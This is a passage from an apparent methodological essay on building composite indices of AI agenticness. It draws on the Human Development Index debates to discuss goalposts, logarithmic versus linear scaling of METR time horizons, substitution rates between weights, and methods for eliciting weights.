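Raising the income ceiling would not change the order of the countries at or below the old ceiling. It would multiply all their income scores by the same factor, and because the index is a geometric mean of three dimension scores, their totals would also change by one common factor. Only the nine countries above the old ceiling could move up, because some or all of their extra income would start to count.

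This protection fails for schooling, because the UNDP takes a plain average of the two schooling indicators before it combines education with the rest. Kuwait scores 0.852 on the Human Development Index and Antigua and Barbuda 0.851. Kuwait has slightly more expected years of schooling (15.9 against 15.5) but far fewer mean years (7.6 against 11.6). If the ceiling for expected years went up from 18 to 20, Kuwait would lose about 0.018 and Antigua and Barbuda about 0.015, and the two would change places even though schooling in both countries had stayed the same.

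If an index of AI systems uses plain averages throughout, as AIVSS and the Agentic Risk Score do, raising the upper goalpost for a measurement in any dimension can change the ranking. The differences between systems on that measurement shrink, so the other measurements have more influence on it.

### Time horizons on two scales

The length of task that a system can complete is a possible proxy for goal complexity, and it covers a much wider range than schooling does. In January, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published estimates of the 50% time horizon for 14 models. This is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

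METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays people to do many of them against the clock and estimates the length of the others. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when t equals h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that h measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work on its own.

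The January figures include 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A builder could normalize them by setting the lower goalpost at GPT-4's figure and the upper one at 16 hours (960 minutes), since METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. For a figure of h minutes, the linear score is (h − 3.5) ÷ (960 − 3.5), and the logarithmic score is ln(h ÷ 3.5) ÷ ln(960 ÷ 3.5). The last two columns repeat the calculation with an upper goalpost of 71 hours, as if a later system had reached that length and the builder had moved the goalpost to match.

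| Model | Horizon in minutes | Linear, 16 hours | Logarithmic, 16 hours | Linear, 71 hours | Logarithmic, 71 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 is more than four times the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the linear scale, but it is the smaller step on the logarithmic scale. Using the higher goalpost lowers Opus 4.5's score from 0.33 to 0.07 on the linear scale and from 0.80 to 0.64 on the logarithmic scale.

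The lower goalpost can also move. On METR's previous set of tasks, the same version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Using 5.4 instead of 3.5 as the goalpost lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's logarithmic score from 0.51 to 0.46 but hardly changes its linear score. A logarithmic scale is sensitive to changes near the bottom, so a weak old model is a poor anchor for it unless that model's horizon has been measured carefully.

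The January values are also a little out of date. On 3 March METR corrected a penalty term that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, it would be 256 minutes, and with the 16-hour goalpost the model's scores would be 0.26 and 0.76.

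Other uncertainties are larger. METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is 0.17 to 0.76 on the linear scale and 0.69 to 0.95 on the logarithmic one. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks and about 7 on the private ones alone. Using only the private tasks lowers its linear score from 0.75 to 0.45 and its logarithmic score from 0.95 to 0.86. The logarithmic scale keeps a strong model's score much steadier, which is a practical reason to prefer it, but it does so partly by making real differences at the top look small.

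### Is the logarithm justified?

The UNDP takes the logarithm of income because extra dollars matter less and less to the rich, but it isn't obvious that the same is true of extra hours of task length for AI. A system that can finish a week's project may replace a contractor, while a system that can only give five-minute answers won't, however many it gives. An economist studying that kind of replacement might reasonably want a scale on which long tasks count for more than they do on a logarithmic scale.

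The better argument for a logarithmic scale is statistical. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, and the horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so equal steps on a logarithmic scale correspond to roughly equal periods of progress. Using the logarithm assumes that doubling a task's length makes it harder for an AI by about the same amount, whether the task is short or long.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by fitting a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AIs. The curve is close to a straight line in the logarithm of time over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

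With the 16-hour goalpost, the stretch from 3.5 to 30 minutes takes up 0.38 of the logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets about three-quarters of its 0.51 there, where progress seems to have been easy. A builder could instead use Fithian's curve to convert minutes into difficulty, then apply min–max to the result. That would probably be the most defensible of the three scales if the aim is to measure capability, but it would need refitting whenever METR changed its tasks, and it would be harder to explain than minutes or doublings.

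The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models process images poorly. If that gap held for a model with a 320-minute horizon on software, its horizon on visual tasks would be 3 to 8 minutes, and its logarithmic score would be between 0 and 0.15 instead of 0.80.

### When the frontier passes the goalpost

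Countries seldom exceed the UNDP's goalposts, and it matters little when they do. Monaco's life expectancy has been above the maximum of 85 since 2011. AI systems could exceed a goalpost much sooner. In January, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the frontier would triple from 320 minutes to 16 hours in about 140 days. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025. It added Claude Mythos Preview 140 days later, on 8 May 2026, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The exact match is luck, but a goalpost set at three times the current best would clearly not last long.

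METR has since raised the top of its scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. Anyone maintaining an index capped at 16 hours would now have to decide how to handle the new results.

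One option is to keep the ceiling and cap the scores, as the UNDP does with income. For AI this would be a bad choice, because the leading systems, the ones people argue about, would all tie at 1. Another option is to keep the ceiling and let scores exceed 1. A system with a 71-hour horizon would then score 1.27 on the logarithmic scale, which is awkward but workable. On the linear scale it would score 4.45, and that score would overwhelm every other dimension.

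Sample-based goalposts avoid both problems because the best system in the group always scores 1. But that means the leader's score doesn't rise as it improves, and every other system's score falls when a new leader appears. The OECD notes that when the lowest and highest values come from all systems and all dates together, the builder has to recalculate the old scores whenever new data arrive. New frontier models come out every few weeks, so a score quoted in a contract or a law would soon be out of date.

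Fixed goalposts make it possible to compare scores over time. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) reports that the global Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its usual annual rise between 1999 and 2019. The index couldn't show such a slowdown if its scale were reset each year to match the best country.

Changing the upper goalpost can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 0.1 ahead of Opus 4.5 on a second dimension, and an index took the plain average of the two dimensions. On the linear scale with a 16-hour goalpost, Opus 4.5 leads by 0.27 on time horizon and ranks higher overall. Raising the goalpost to 71 hours shrinks that lead to 0.06, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks higher. On the logarithmic scale, the same change shrinks the lead only from 0.30 to 0.24, so Opus 4.5 stays ahead.

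A builder could drop the upper goalpost and count doublings from GPT-4 instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then score 4.1, Opus 4.5 would score 6.5 and a 71-hour system would score 10.2, and these scores would not change when a better model arrived. The builder would still have to decide how many doublings count as one grade of autonomy. An upper goalpost puts that decision in the formula, where it is much easier to overlook.

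A published index would probably do best to use fixed, dated goalposts on a logarithmic scale and print the raw minutes alongside the scores. When the builder has to raise the ceiling, it should rescore the older systems on the new scale and publish both versions for at least one edition, so that readers can tell whether the systems or the formula changed.

### Grades have an order but no distances

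Differences in minutes are meaningful, even if people disagree about the right scale, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy from 0 to 5, like OWASP's ratings, only give an order. An insurer might well think the biggest step is from 3 to 4, where a system begins to make critical decisions without human input in certain circumstances.

Dividing the grades by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, but it treats every step as equal. Suppose system A has grades of 4 and 1 on two dimensions, and system B has 2 and 3. Their totals tie at 5. If the step from 3 to 4 counts double, A scores higher, 6 to 5. If the step from 1 to 2 counts double, B scores higher, 7 to 6. All three scalings keep the grades in the same order, so the grade definitions give no reason to prefer one over the others.

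Any average of grades, including an average of the four published profiles, assumes a spacing between grades that the graders never specified. If one system is graded at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it stays ahead whatever the spacing. In other cases, the builder should either argue for a particular spacing or try several and report which comparisons come out the same under all of them.

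## What a weight means

The weights in a weighted average set how much gain on one dimension makes up for a loss on another, and the same weights set different amounts under different aggregation rules. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that these weights cannot represent how important each dimension is, though a builder who gives autonomy a weight of 0.4 and generality a weight of 0.2 usually means that autonomy is twice as important.

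### The arithmetic mean has a fixed rate of exchange

With A for autonomy, E for efficacy, C for goal complexity and G for generality, the weighted arithmetic mean of a profile is

index = w_A × A + w_E × E + w_C × C + w_G × G

If a system loses one level of autonomy, its index falls by w_A. Each extra level of generality adds w_G, so making up the loss takes w_A ÷ w_G extra levels of generality. Munda and Nardo call this ratio the substitution rate. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the rate is two levels, whether the system's grades are high or low.

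With equal weights, a gain of one point on one dimension makes up for a loss of one point on another. A Waymo car, with grades of 4, 4, 4 and 2, has a total of 14. A car graded 3, 4, 4 and 3 would have the same total, although it would need a person for critical decisions and could do other work besides driving.

An arithmetic mean allows this kind of compensation without limit. The OECD gives the example of a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, such as income and unemployment. Its average is 6, the same as a country that scores 6 on all four, although living conditions in the two would be very different.

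The rate also depends on the units. Munda and Nardo imagine an index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of national income. If the builder divides each country's income by the largest in the group, €100 million is 0.1 per cent of the largest income. If the builder uses income per head instead, the same sum is €100 per person in a country of a million people, or 0.3 per cent of the highest income per head. To keep the same trade-off, the builder has to roughly triple the weight on species relative to the weight on income, even though nobody's view of their importance has changed.

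Suppose an index gives equal weight to autonomy, as a grade divided by 5, and to METR's time horizon, on a scale that starts at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. One level of autonomy is then worth 0.2 on the time-horizon scale, but the amount of time this represents depends on how the time horizon is normalized.

| Time-horizon scale | What offsets one level of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 16-hour ceiling | Tasks about 3 times as long |
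| Logarithmic, 71-hour ceiling | Tasks about 4 times as long |
| Linear, 16-hour ceiling | Tasks about 3 hours longer |
| Linear, 71-hour ceiling | Tasks about 14 hours longer |

The weights are equal in all four rows. A weight of 0.5 on time horizon is the value of going from the bottom of that scale to the top, so its meaning changes when the builder moves a goalpost. Importance doesn't depend on the scale in this way. As Munda and Nardo point out, someone who thinks protected species matter more than income thinks so whatever units are used to measure them.

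### The geometric mean has a rate that depends on the scores

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

index = A^w_A × E^w_E × C^w_C × G^w_G

Here the weights determine what percentage rise in one component offsets a given percentage fall in another. A 1 per cent fall in autonomy needs a rise of about w_A ÷ w_G per cent in generality to offset it. Chojecki's AAI-Index, for example, gives self-revision a weight of 1.5 and embodiment a weight of 0.5, so a rise of about 3 per cent in embodiment offsets a 1 per cent fall in self-revision.

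In levels, the rate is (w_A ÷ w_G) × (G ÷ A), so it varies between systems. The table shows the rate at equal weights for the profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Generality that offsets one level of autonomy: arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
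| Waymo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The geometric figures are exact only for small changes. If Waymo lost a whole level of autonomy, its generality would have to rise by 0.67 to keep the index the same. If it gained a level, its generality could fall by only 0.4.

With a geometric mean, a system therefore gains most by improving its weakest dimension. In the OECD example, the country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has a geometric mean of 2.14, while the balanced country has 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores by one point would raise its index by 19 per cent, while the same improvement would raise the balanced country's by 4 per cent.

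Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019), in *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, show how a geometric mean falls when a country raises a high score at the expense of a low one. In their example, a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. If it gains a point on water and loses one on sanitation, its arithmetic mean stays the same but its geometric mean falls by nearly a third. The reverse trade raises the geometric mean by about 15 per cent.

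The geometric mean also depends on where the grades start. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had numbered their levels from 1 to 6, with the same definitions, Waymo would have 5 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and its rate would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. With an arithmetic mean, the renumbering would not change the rate.

With equal weights, the arithmetic and geometric means rank the four published profiles in the same order: Waymo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo. With weights of 0.25 for autonomy, 0.25 for efficacy, 0.1 for goal complexity and 0.4 for generality, the arithmetic mean puts Waymo ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.20 to 3.10, but the geometric mean puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead, 3.09 to 3.03. The system these weights favour therefore depends on which mean the builder uses.

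### Counting majorities

Munda and Nardo conclude that weights can express importance only if the builder uses a rule that ignores the size of the differences between systems. The rules they prefer go back to the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on voting. Each dimension gets a number of votes equal to its weight. For every pair of systems, the builder gives each system the weights of the dimensions on which it does better, plus half the weight of any tied dimension. The system with more than half of the total weight wins the pair.

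The table below compares the four profiles, with each dimension weighted 0.25. Each entry is the share of the weight that the system in the row wins against the system in the column.

| | Waymo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | – | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.375 | – | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | – | 0.75 |
| AlphaGo | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | – |

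Waymo beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, ties on goal complexity and loses on generality. It beats ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo more easily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beats both of those systems, and ChatGPT-3.5 beats AlphaGo, so the ranking is the same as with the two means.

This rule suits the profiles better than either mean because it uses only the order of the grades. It doesn't matter whether the step from 3 to 4 in autonomy is bigger than the step from 1 to 2, and the builder doesn't have to normalize anything. A dimension with twice the weight of another has twice the votes in every comparison, which is close to what people mean by "twice as important". The OECD adds that no dimension should have more than half of the total weight, since it would then decide every comparison in which it wasn't tied.

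The rule is called non-compensatory, but a system can still make up for a loss on one dimension by winning on others. Waymo, for example, comes first despite losing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on generality. The rule ignores the size of a lead, so a very large lead on one dimension counts for no more than a small one. This is a serious loss of information. A system with grades of 3, 3, 3 and 0 would beat one with 2, 2, 2 and 5 by 0.75 to 0.25, although the second leads by five levels on the last dimension and has the higher average.

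Majority counts can also produce cycles. Take three systems with grades of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three equally weighted dimensions. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two dimensions to one. The OECD recommends choosing the ranking that agrees with the most votes across all pairs, which resolves many such cycles but not this one, because three rankings tie.

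A simpler rule gives each system points for its rank on each dimension and adds them up. The OECD warns that this can reverse a ranking when the lowest-scoring entry drops out. In its example, seven indicators rank four countries, which finish with 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Without the last country, the other three get 6, 7 and 8, so their order reverses. Removing an obsolete chatbot could likewise change the leader of an AI index that used this rule. Majority counts can have the same problem, but the OECD says it is less likely.

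The choice of rule can change rankings substantially in real data. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. With equal weights under all three rules, South Korea came 5th with the arithmetic mean, 9th with majority counts and 16th with the geometric mean. Belgium came 14th, 17th and 9th respectively. South Korea's low figures for royalties and the internet probably explain its fall under the geometric mean.

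A builder who is unsure how much compensation to allow can report a range. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) do this for well-being in the Italian regions, giving each region an interval that depends on how far one indicator may make up for another. A simple version for AI systems could run from the lowest grade, which allows no compensation, to the arithmetic mean. Waymo's range would be 2 to 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would be 3 to 3.25. The ranges show that Waymo comes first only if its other strengths are allowed to make up for its narrowness, which the means alone do not show.

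### The Human Development Index changes its rule

The most closely argued dispute about exchange rates between components concerns the Human Development Index. Until 2010, the UNDP took the arithmetic mean of each country's scores for health, education and income. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), a research paper for the UNDP, proposed the geometric mean instead, and the UNDP adopted it in its 2010 report. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) calls this change arguably the report's most significant innovation in measurement.

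The UNDP wanted to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the report, explained the reasoning in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the new rule, an improvement in a dimension counts for more when a country has less of it, whereas under the old rule the starting point made no difference.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) worked out the value of life implied by the new rule by calculating how much extra income per head would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. The amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3 per cent of average income there. It was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, while average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the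 poorest.

Ravallion concluded that a policy which raised Zimbabwe's income by $0.52 per person and cut its life expectancy by a year would count as promoting human development under the Human Development Index. The index's switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

The goalposts that the UNDP uses today show why. With an arithmetic mean, they imply that

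value of a year = income × ln(75,000 ÷ 100) ÷ (85 − 20)

This is about 10 per cent of average income in every country below the income ceiling. With a geometric mean, the formula becomes

value of a year = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

The table applies both to two invented countries.

| Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
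|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,090 | $5,180 |

The poor country's normalized score is 0.62 for health and 0.35 for income. Because income is its weaker dimension, the geometric mean raises the value of extra income and lowers the implied value of a year of life. Zimbabwe's income in Ravallion's data was only just above the lower goalpost, so its income score and the implied value of a year of life were both near zero. The UNDP chose the geometric mean to protect countries' weakest dimensions, and where that dimension was income, the choice produced these low values for a year of life.

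Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not welfare. He thought it wrong to read its trade-offs as the value of a life, and said the large differences between countries meant only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also thought the practical effect was small. Africa's average score was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new rule and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one.

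His point about capabilities makes the figures for rich countries easier to accept, but not the figure for Zimbabwe. Even if the index measures capabilities, it implies that an extra 51 cents of income expands a Zimbabwean's capabilities as much as an extra year of life expectancy does, which is no easier to believe.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) replies that Rodríguez's position is inconsistent. How far dimensions can substitute for one another is a matter of trade-offs, so anyone who changes the rule for combining dimensions because of substitution already cares about trade-offs. Ravallion also showed that the logarithm of income was only part of the explanation, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen, especially in poor countries. Schooling had the opposite problem, as Ravallion (2012) argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*,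 because the new index valued an extra year of it at many times its economic return.

Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw and proposed the Chakravarty index, a formula that would relax it with less extreme trade-offs. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that this formula has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. He traced each fault to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without them. A builder who checks only the trade-offs or only the rankings can therefore miss a fault in the other.

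### Would anyone defend the rate?

In a World Bank blog post, Ravallion (2011) asked the UNDP to argue its case openly if it thought economic growth was the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe. Otherwise, the priority might be an accident of the formula. The same request is reasonable for an index of agenticness. Alongside the weights, the builder should publish a few exchange rates in ordinary terms, such as how much longer a system's tasks would have to be to make up for a one-level drop in autonomy. Under a rule like the geometric mean, these rates vary between systems, so the builder should publish them for several real systems, including the weakest.

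Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already make this kind of trade-off explicit within one dimension, efficacy. Their matrix counts one more step of control the same as one more step towards the physical world, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly what to object to.

Equal weights and an arithmetic mean imply that one level of autonomy offsets one level of generality, so this is the obvious rate to test. At that rate, under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, two systems that match on efficacy and goal complexity are equally agentic if they differ as follows.

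- One acts without any oversight, in several domains that call for different abilities (autonomy 5, generality 3).
- The other acts alone only in certain circumstances and has a person overseeing it in the rest, but works across most human cognitive domains (autonomy 4, generality 4).

An economist studying jobs would probably consider the second system much more important, because a firm could use it for most office work and pay somebody to supervise. An insurer would probably worry more about the first, because nobody could step in. Neither would rate the two systems equally. Further down the scales, the difference between a system with grades of 2 and 1 and one with grades of 1 and 2 would matter little to either of them, yet the arithmetic mean trades one grade for the other at the same rate there.

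The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and the one-for-one rate between autonomy and generality comes from a drafting decision, so it is hard to defend as a neutral default, even for builders who know of no better rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades for each dimension. If they had divided generality into eleven, with a new grade halfway between each adjacent pair, one level of autonomy would offset only half a present level of generality in the raw total. Dividing each scale by its maximum would restore the old rate, but only by assuming that the whole range of autonomy is worth the whole range of generality, which needs its own defence.

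A fixed rate also assumes that the trade-off between two dimensions doesn't depend on the others. The OECD explains that adding up scores is valid only when this holds, and gives acid pollution as an exception, because several pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Autonomy and efficacy seem to interact in a similar way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to full autonomy chiefly where a system's effects are not contained, so an extra level of autonomy should count for more in a system that can move money or machinery than in one that can only play Go.

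A geometric mean doesn't solve this. The rate at which it trades autonomy for generality depends on those two scores but not on efficacy. A builder could write a formula that gives autonomy more weight relative to generality as efficacy rises, but would have to justify how fast that weight rises. Majority counts need no trade-off rate, but they ignore how far apart the systems' scores are.

A one-for-one rate of exchange between components is probably easiest to defend when an index has a single stated purpose. An economist could estimate how much extra supervision a firm would accept in return for a wider range of work, then check the estimate against what firms pay. For agenticness in general, there is no such trade-off to observe.

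## Ways of choosing the weights

Weights can come from the data, from judgement or from both. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing* (Decancq and Lugo, 2013) surveys eight methods that economists use. Data-driven methods derive the weights from the scores, for instance from correlations between dimensions. Normative methods base them on a view of what each dimension is worth. Hybrid methods combine people's scores with what those people value.

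Data-driven methods base the weights on the spread of the scores, but that spread can't show how much a dimension ought to count. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Normative methods avoid this problem, but the builder must decide whose values to use. Decancq and Lugo call it paternalism when an index rates people's lives by values they don't hold.

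Paternalism takes a different form in an index of AI systems, because a system such as a Go program has no view on how to weight its own traits. Developers, customers, regulators and the people a system affects may all have views on whether autonomy matters more than generality. In an earlier version of their survey, Decancq and Lugo said that weights should be explicit, chosen with the trade-offs in mind, and consistent with people's preferences. All three requirements can apply to an agenticness index, as long as the builder says whose preferences count.

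### Equal weights

Equal weighting is the most common method in the studies that Decancq and Lugo survey. Researchers who use it say that it is simple, that all dimensions matter equally, or that they have no reliable basis for choosing other weights. Decancq and Lugo also quote a description of it as "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong".

Not knowing which dimensions matter more is probably the weakest reason for weighting them equally, though it is the most tempting one for agenticness. Equal weights depend entirely on how the builder divided up the dimensions, and someone with no opinion about the dimensions would have no opinion about that division either. Suppose an index gives autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality a weight of 0.25 each. If the builder splits autonomy into two components, how often a person must approve an action and whether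 a person can step in, equal weights across the five components give autonomy 0.4 in total and the other three dimensions 0.2 each. In the ARC framework of Liu and colleagues, three of the twelve dimensions concern data, so data gets a quarter of the average without any argument that it should.

Evidence on whether people endorse equal weights is mixed. Decancq and Lugo describe an electronic survey that asked development researchers around the world to rate each component of the Human Development Index from 0 to 10. The average weights did not differ statistically from equal ones. This gives some support for equal weights, but average weights can also be close to equal when respondents disagree in opposite directions. If half of a panel gave generality 50 points out of 100 and the other half gave it none, the average would be 25, the equal weight for four dimensions, although nobody had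 proposed it.

Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, found the opposite. They simulated a vote on nine sets of weights, using a survey in which 1,552 people in Flanders rated the importance of nine aspects of life, such as health, education and work. A respondent's support for a set depended on how many pairs of aspects had the same order in both the set and the respondent's ratings. Equal weights got the least support, 24 per cent, and the most popular set got 40 per cent.

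The simulated vote is weaker evidence against equal weights than it looks, because it measures only whether people agree with the order of the weights, not their size. Equal weights rank every pair of aspects as a tie, so they win support only from respondents who rated both aspects exactly alike. A set based on how common each kind of deprivation was got 38 per cent, although its weights ran only from 0.10 to 0.12 and would give nearly the same scores as equal weights. The vote does show that most people don't think everything matters equally, which is a good reason to ask them.

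### Dividing a hundred points

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the dimensions according to how important they think each one is. The OECD sets out four steps: choose the experts, collect their allocations, average them, and, optionally, repeat the exercise until the experts converge. The method is quick and easy to follow.

Decancq and Lugo give two examples. For an index of active citizenship, one builder questioned 27 sociologists, political scientists, policymakers and education specialists and took the median allocation, which one expert with unusual views can't shift much. For air pollution, 400 German experts from very different backgrounds allocated points to indicators, and their answers were very consistent. But air pollution has agreed measurements and known effects, so their consistency is probably a poor guide to how well experts would agree about agenticness.

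The OECD warns that experts become inconsistent when they have more than about ten indicators to weigh, because giving a point to one means taking it from another. OWASP's ten factors are at that limit and ARC's twelve dimensions are beyond it. Four dimensions are easy enough to weigh. A builder with a longer list could ask experts to divide points among the dimensions first, then among the measurements within each.

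Experts may also weight indicators by urgency instead of importance. In the OECD's example, an expert gives more weight to ozone emissions because governments have done too little about them. An AI security specialist who thought that developers neglected the risks of long-term memory could similarly give memory more weight. That weight would be out of date once developers paid attention to those risks, even if memory still contributed just as much to agenticness.

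Opinion polls usually ask people how concerned they are about an issue, because the OECD notes that the public finds this easier than dividing 100 points. But people can be very concerned about a property that adds little to a system's agenticness, such as its use of personal data.

### Comparing two dimensions at a time

The analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, breaks the choice of weights into easier pairwise comparisons. For each pair of dimensions, an expert says which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). For example, an expert might judge autonomy twice as important as efficacy, efficacy twice as important as generality, and autonomy four times as important as generality. The builder puts these ratings in a square table, with the inverse of each rating for the reverse comparison.

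| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Efficacy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Generality | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Each dimension's weight is its cube root divided by 3.5, the sum of the three cube roots. The general method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights as the cube roots when there are three dimensions.

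These answers are perfectly consistent, because 2 times 2 is 4. If the expert had instead said that autonomy was only 2 times as important as generality, the weights would be 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. To measure the inconsistency, the builder computes the table's largest eigenvalue. This is exactly 3 for a consistent table of three dimensions, and here it is 3.054. The consistency ratio is

((3.054 − 3) ÷ 2) ÷ 0.58 = 0.05

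where 0.58 is the average value of (eigenvalue − 3) ÷ 2 for tables that somebody fills in at random. The OECD gives 0.1 as the usual upper limit, although many people accept 0.2.

| Autonomy compared with generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

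The test is quite lenient. With the other two answers fixed, an expert can rate autonomy any whole number from 2 to 9 times as important as generality and stay within the limit of 0.1. Generality's weight varies by a factor of two across those answers, which is enough to change a ranking. If the index uses only these three dimensions and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, an answer of 2 puts ChatGPT-3.5 ahead of AlphaGo, 2.20 to 1.99. An answer of 4 ties them at 2.14, and an answer of 9 puts AlphaGo ahead, 2.31 to 2.10.

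The scale itself can also create inconsistency. An expert who thinks autonomy is 4 times as important as efficacy, and efficacy 4 times as important as generality, should rate autonomy 16 times as important as generality, but the scale stops at 9.

The number of questions grows quickly, from 3 for three dimensions to 6 for four, 45 for OWASP's ten factors and 66 for ARC's twelve dimensions. Setting the weights requires only one fewer question than there are dimensions, but the extra questions make the weights less sensitive to a single careless answer and make the consistency check possible.

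A deeper problem is that the expert is asked which dimension is more important, but an average uses the resulting weights as trade-offs. The expert in the example has agreed, perhaps without knowing it, that one grade of autonomy is worth four grades of generality. A consistency ratio of zero does not show that the expert would accept this trade-off. A builder can ask the expert directly, and should change the weights if the answer is no.

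### Choosing between whole profiles

In a choice experiment, respondents choose between two complete descriptions without seeing any weights, and the builder works out which weights best explain their choices. The OECD calls the general approach conjoint analysis and recommends it for finding out what people would give up, which they seldom reveal when asked only how important something is.

*Testing the expert based weights* (Watson, Dibben and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment for England's Index of Multiple Deprivation, which helps the government decide which areas get extra money. Experts set the weights of the index's seven dimensions: 22.5 per cent each for income and employment, 13.5 per cent each for health and education, and 9.3 per cent each for housing and services, living environment, and crime.

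The experiment had four steps.

1. Watson and colleagues described hypothetical people as either deprived or not deprived on each dimension, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible descriptions.
2. They paired each description with its mirror image, so that a dimension on which one person was deprived was always one on which the other wasn't.
3. They posted questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen households, with 16 pairs in each. For every pair, the respondent said which person most needed additional government support.
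4. They estimated how much each kind of deprivation raised the chance that respondents would choose a person, then divided each effect by the sum of the effects to get weights.

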